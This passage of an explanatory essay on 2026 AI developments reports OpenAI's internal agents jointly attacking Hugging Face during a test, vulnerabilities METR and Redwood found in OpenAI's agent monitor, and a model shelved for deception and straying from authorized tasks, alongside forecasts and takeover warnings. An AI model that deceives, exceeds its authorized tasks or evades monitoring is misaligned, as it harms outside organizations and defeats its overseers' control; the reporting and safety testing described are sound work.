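The break-in clearly led to METR's investigation and California's lawsuit, but its contribution to the task force is less clear. The lawsuit has not yet produced binding action either, because a court still has to decide whether OpenAI must change anything. The federal government has not been unusually slow, since governments took five months to adopt the two treaties after Chernobyl and Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The pace of the technology is more worrying, because AI can roughly double in ability in the same four months.

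METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

Moody objects to saying that agents "go rogue", because the phrase treats software as a person and hides more important issues. The correction is useful, since a company had built the agents, set the test and failed to contain them, and California's case rests on the claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. But the incident is serious however it is described. Hundreds of programs meant to work separately attacked an outside organization together, and a company needs to be able to prevent that.

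### A release stopped by internal tests

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

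OpenAI's decision is stronger evidence than the precautions of 2025 that internal tests matter, because the company gave up a planned product while competing with Anthropic and Google. The decision also differs from a capability trigger because the reported problem was how the model behaved rather than what it could do, so OpenAI did not need to estimate whether an outsider could misuse it.

The delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said that month that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was, or whether OpenAI would have decided the same way if a rival had been further ahead. Shelving a release keeps a model from the public, but the model can still do harm during internal use, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test.

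### Who underestimated the pace

On 24 October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Group | How its forecasts compared with events |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with strong records on other subjects | Much too slow |
| The public | Much too slow |
| AI experts | Too slow, but closer |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too optimistic |

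Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI's progress, but he still underestimated it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

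One reason is that growth sped up. Todd (2026) calculated in an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Someone who expected 2025 and 2026 to match 2024 would have forecast about a 10-fold rise over the two years. At the rates Todd found, revenue would rise about 38-fold if the early 2026 pace lasted all year.

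Specialists in measuring AI were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise was unexpected to Mowshowitz, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up.

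Over these 18 months, anyone who believed what company leaders said about their own products would have been closer to the truth than anyone who dismissed it as advertising. It is still reasonable to discount such claims, and this record does not show that the leaders are reliable in general. The record is short, and many of the questions depended on the same trend, so forecasters who misjudged that trend would have got most of them wrong. The scores also cover only ability and revenue, so they do not show whether the same groups underestimate danger.

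Experts still disagree widely about what comes next. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the METR assessment led many forecasters to reconsider. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, warned that AI systems might be able to seize control within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that a rapid acceleration produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. By the definition used for fission and ozone, experts have not yet recognized that this danger is close.

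### The public and the president

An October 2026 AP-NORC poll found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, though a single poll cannot show that opinion has changed. The November midterm elections suggest that the subject has become more important to politicians, as candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news outlet Transformer judged that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and those funded by the industry did poorly, though AI seemed to decide few races.

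Voters' worries differ from those of AI researchers. In Anthropic's August surveys, 91% of staff who responded and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. So the public can want slower development without expecting anything like what the companies expect.

President Trump's position changed quickly, but not consistently. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced the task force, led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". This is a kind of official recognition, but Trump does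 not want it to lead to much binding action.

### Whether precaution is being overdone

Someone can accept that AI is improving and still argue against more precaution. METR's findings cover tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than deciding what to research. The findings come from one company, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. No model has caused a catastrophe, but safeguards already block some legitimate questions and delay useful products. A country that slows down alone may also lose the lead to another.

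Moody filed his article under the heading "Pascal's-AI-wager", a reference to arguments that justify any sacrifice by imagining an infinite loss. That objection is fair when someone offers only a tiny probability of disaster, but it is weaker in the present disagreement, because even Erdil puts the chance of a rapid acceleration at around 20%. If such an acceleration had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of leading to disaster, the overall chance would be 1%, and a precaution that removed the danger would be worth taking if it cost less than a hundredth of the loss. Security and testing would easily meet that standard if the loss were as large as people fear. A long halt to development would cost far more and might not work if other countries continued, so whether it is worthwhile depends much more on the numbers.

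Getting better evidence would be easier. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report. Legislators could then examine the redacted findings without revealing them to the company's competitors.
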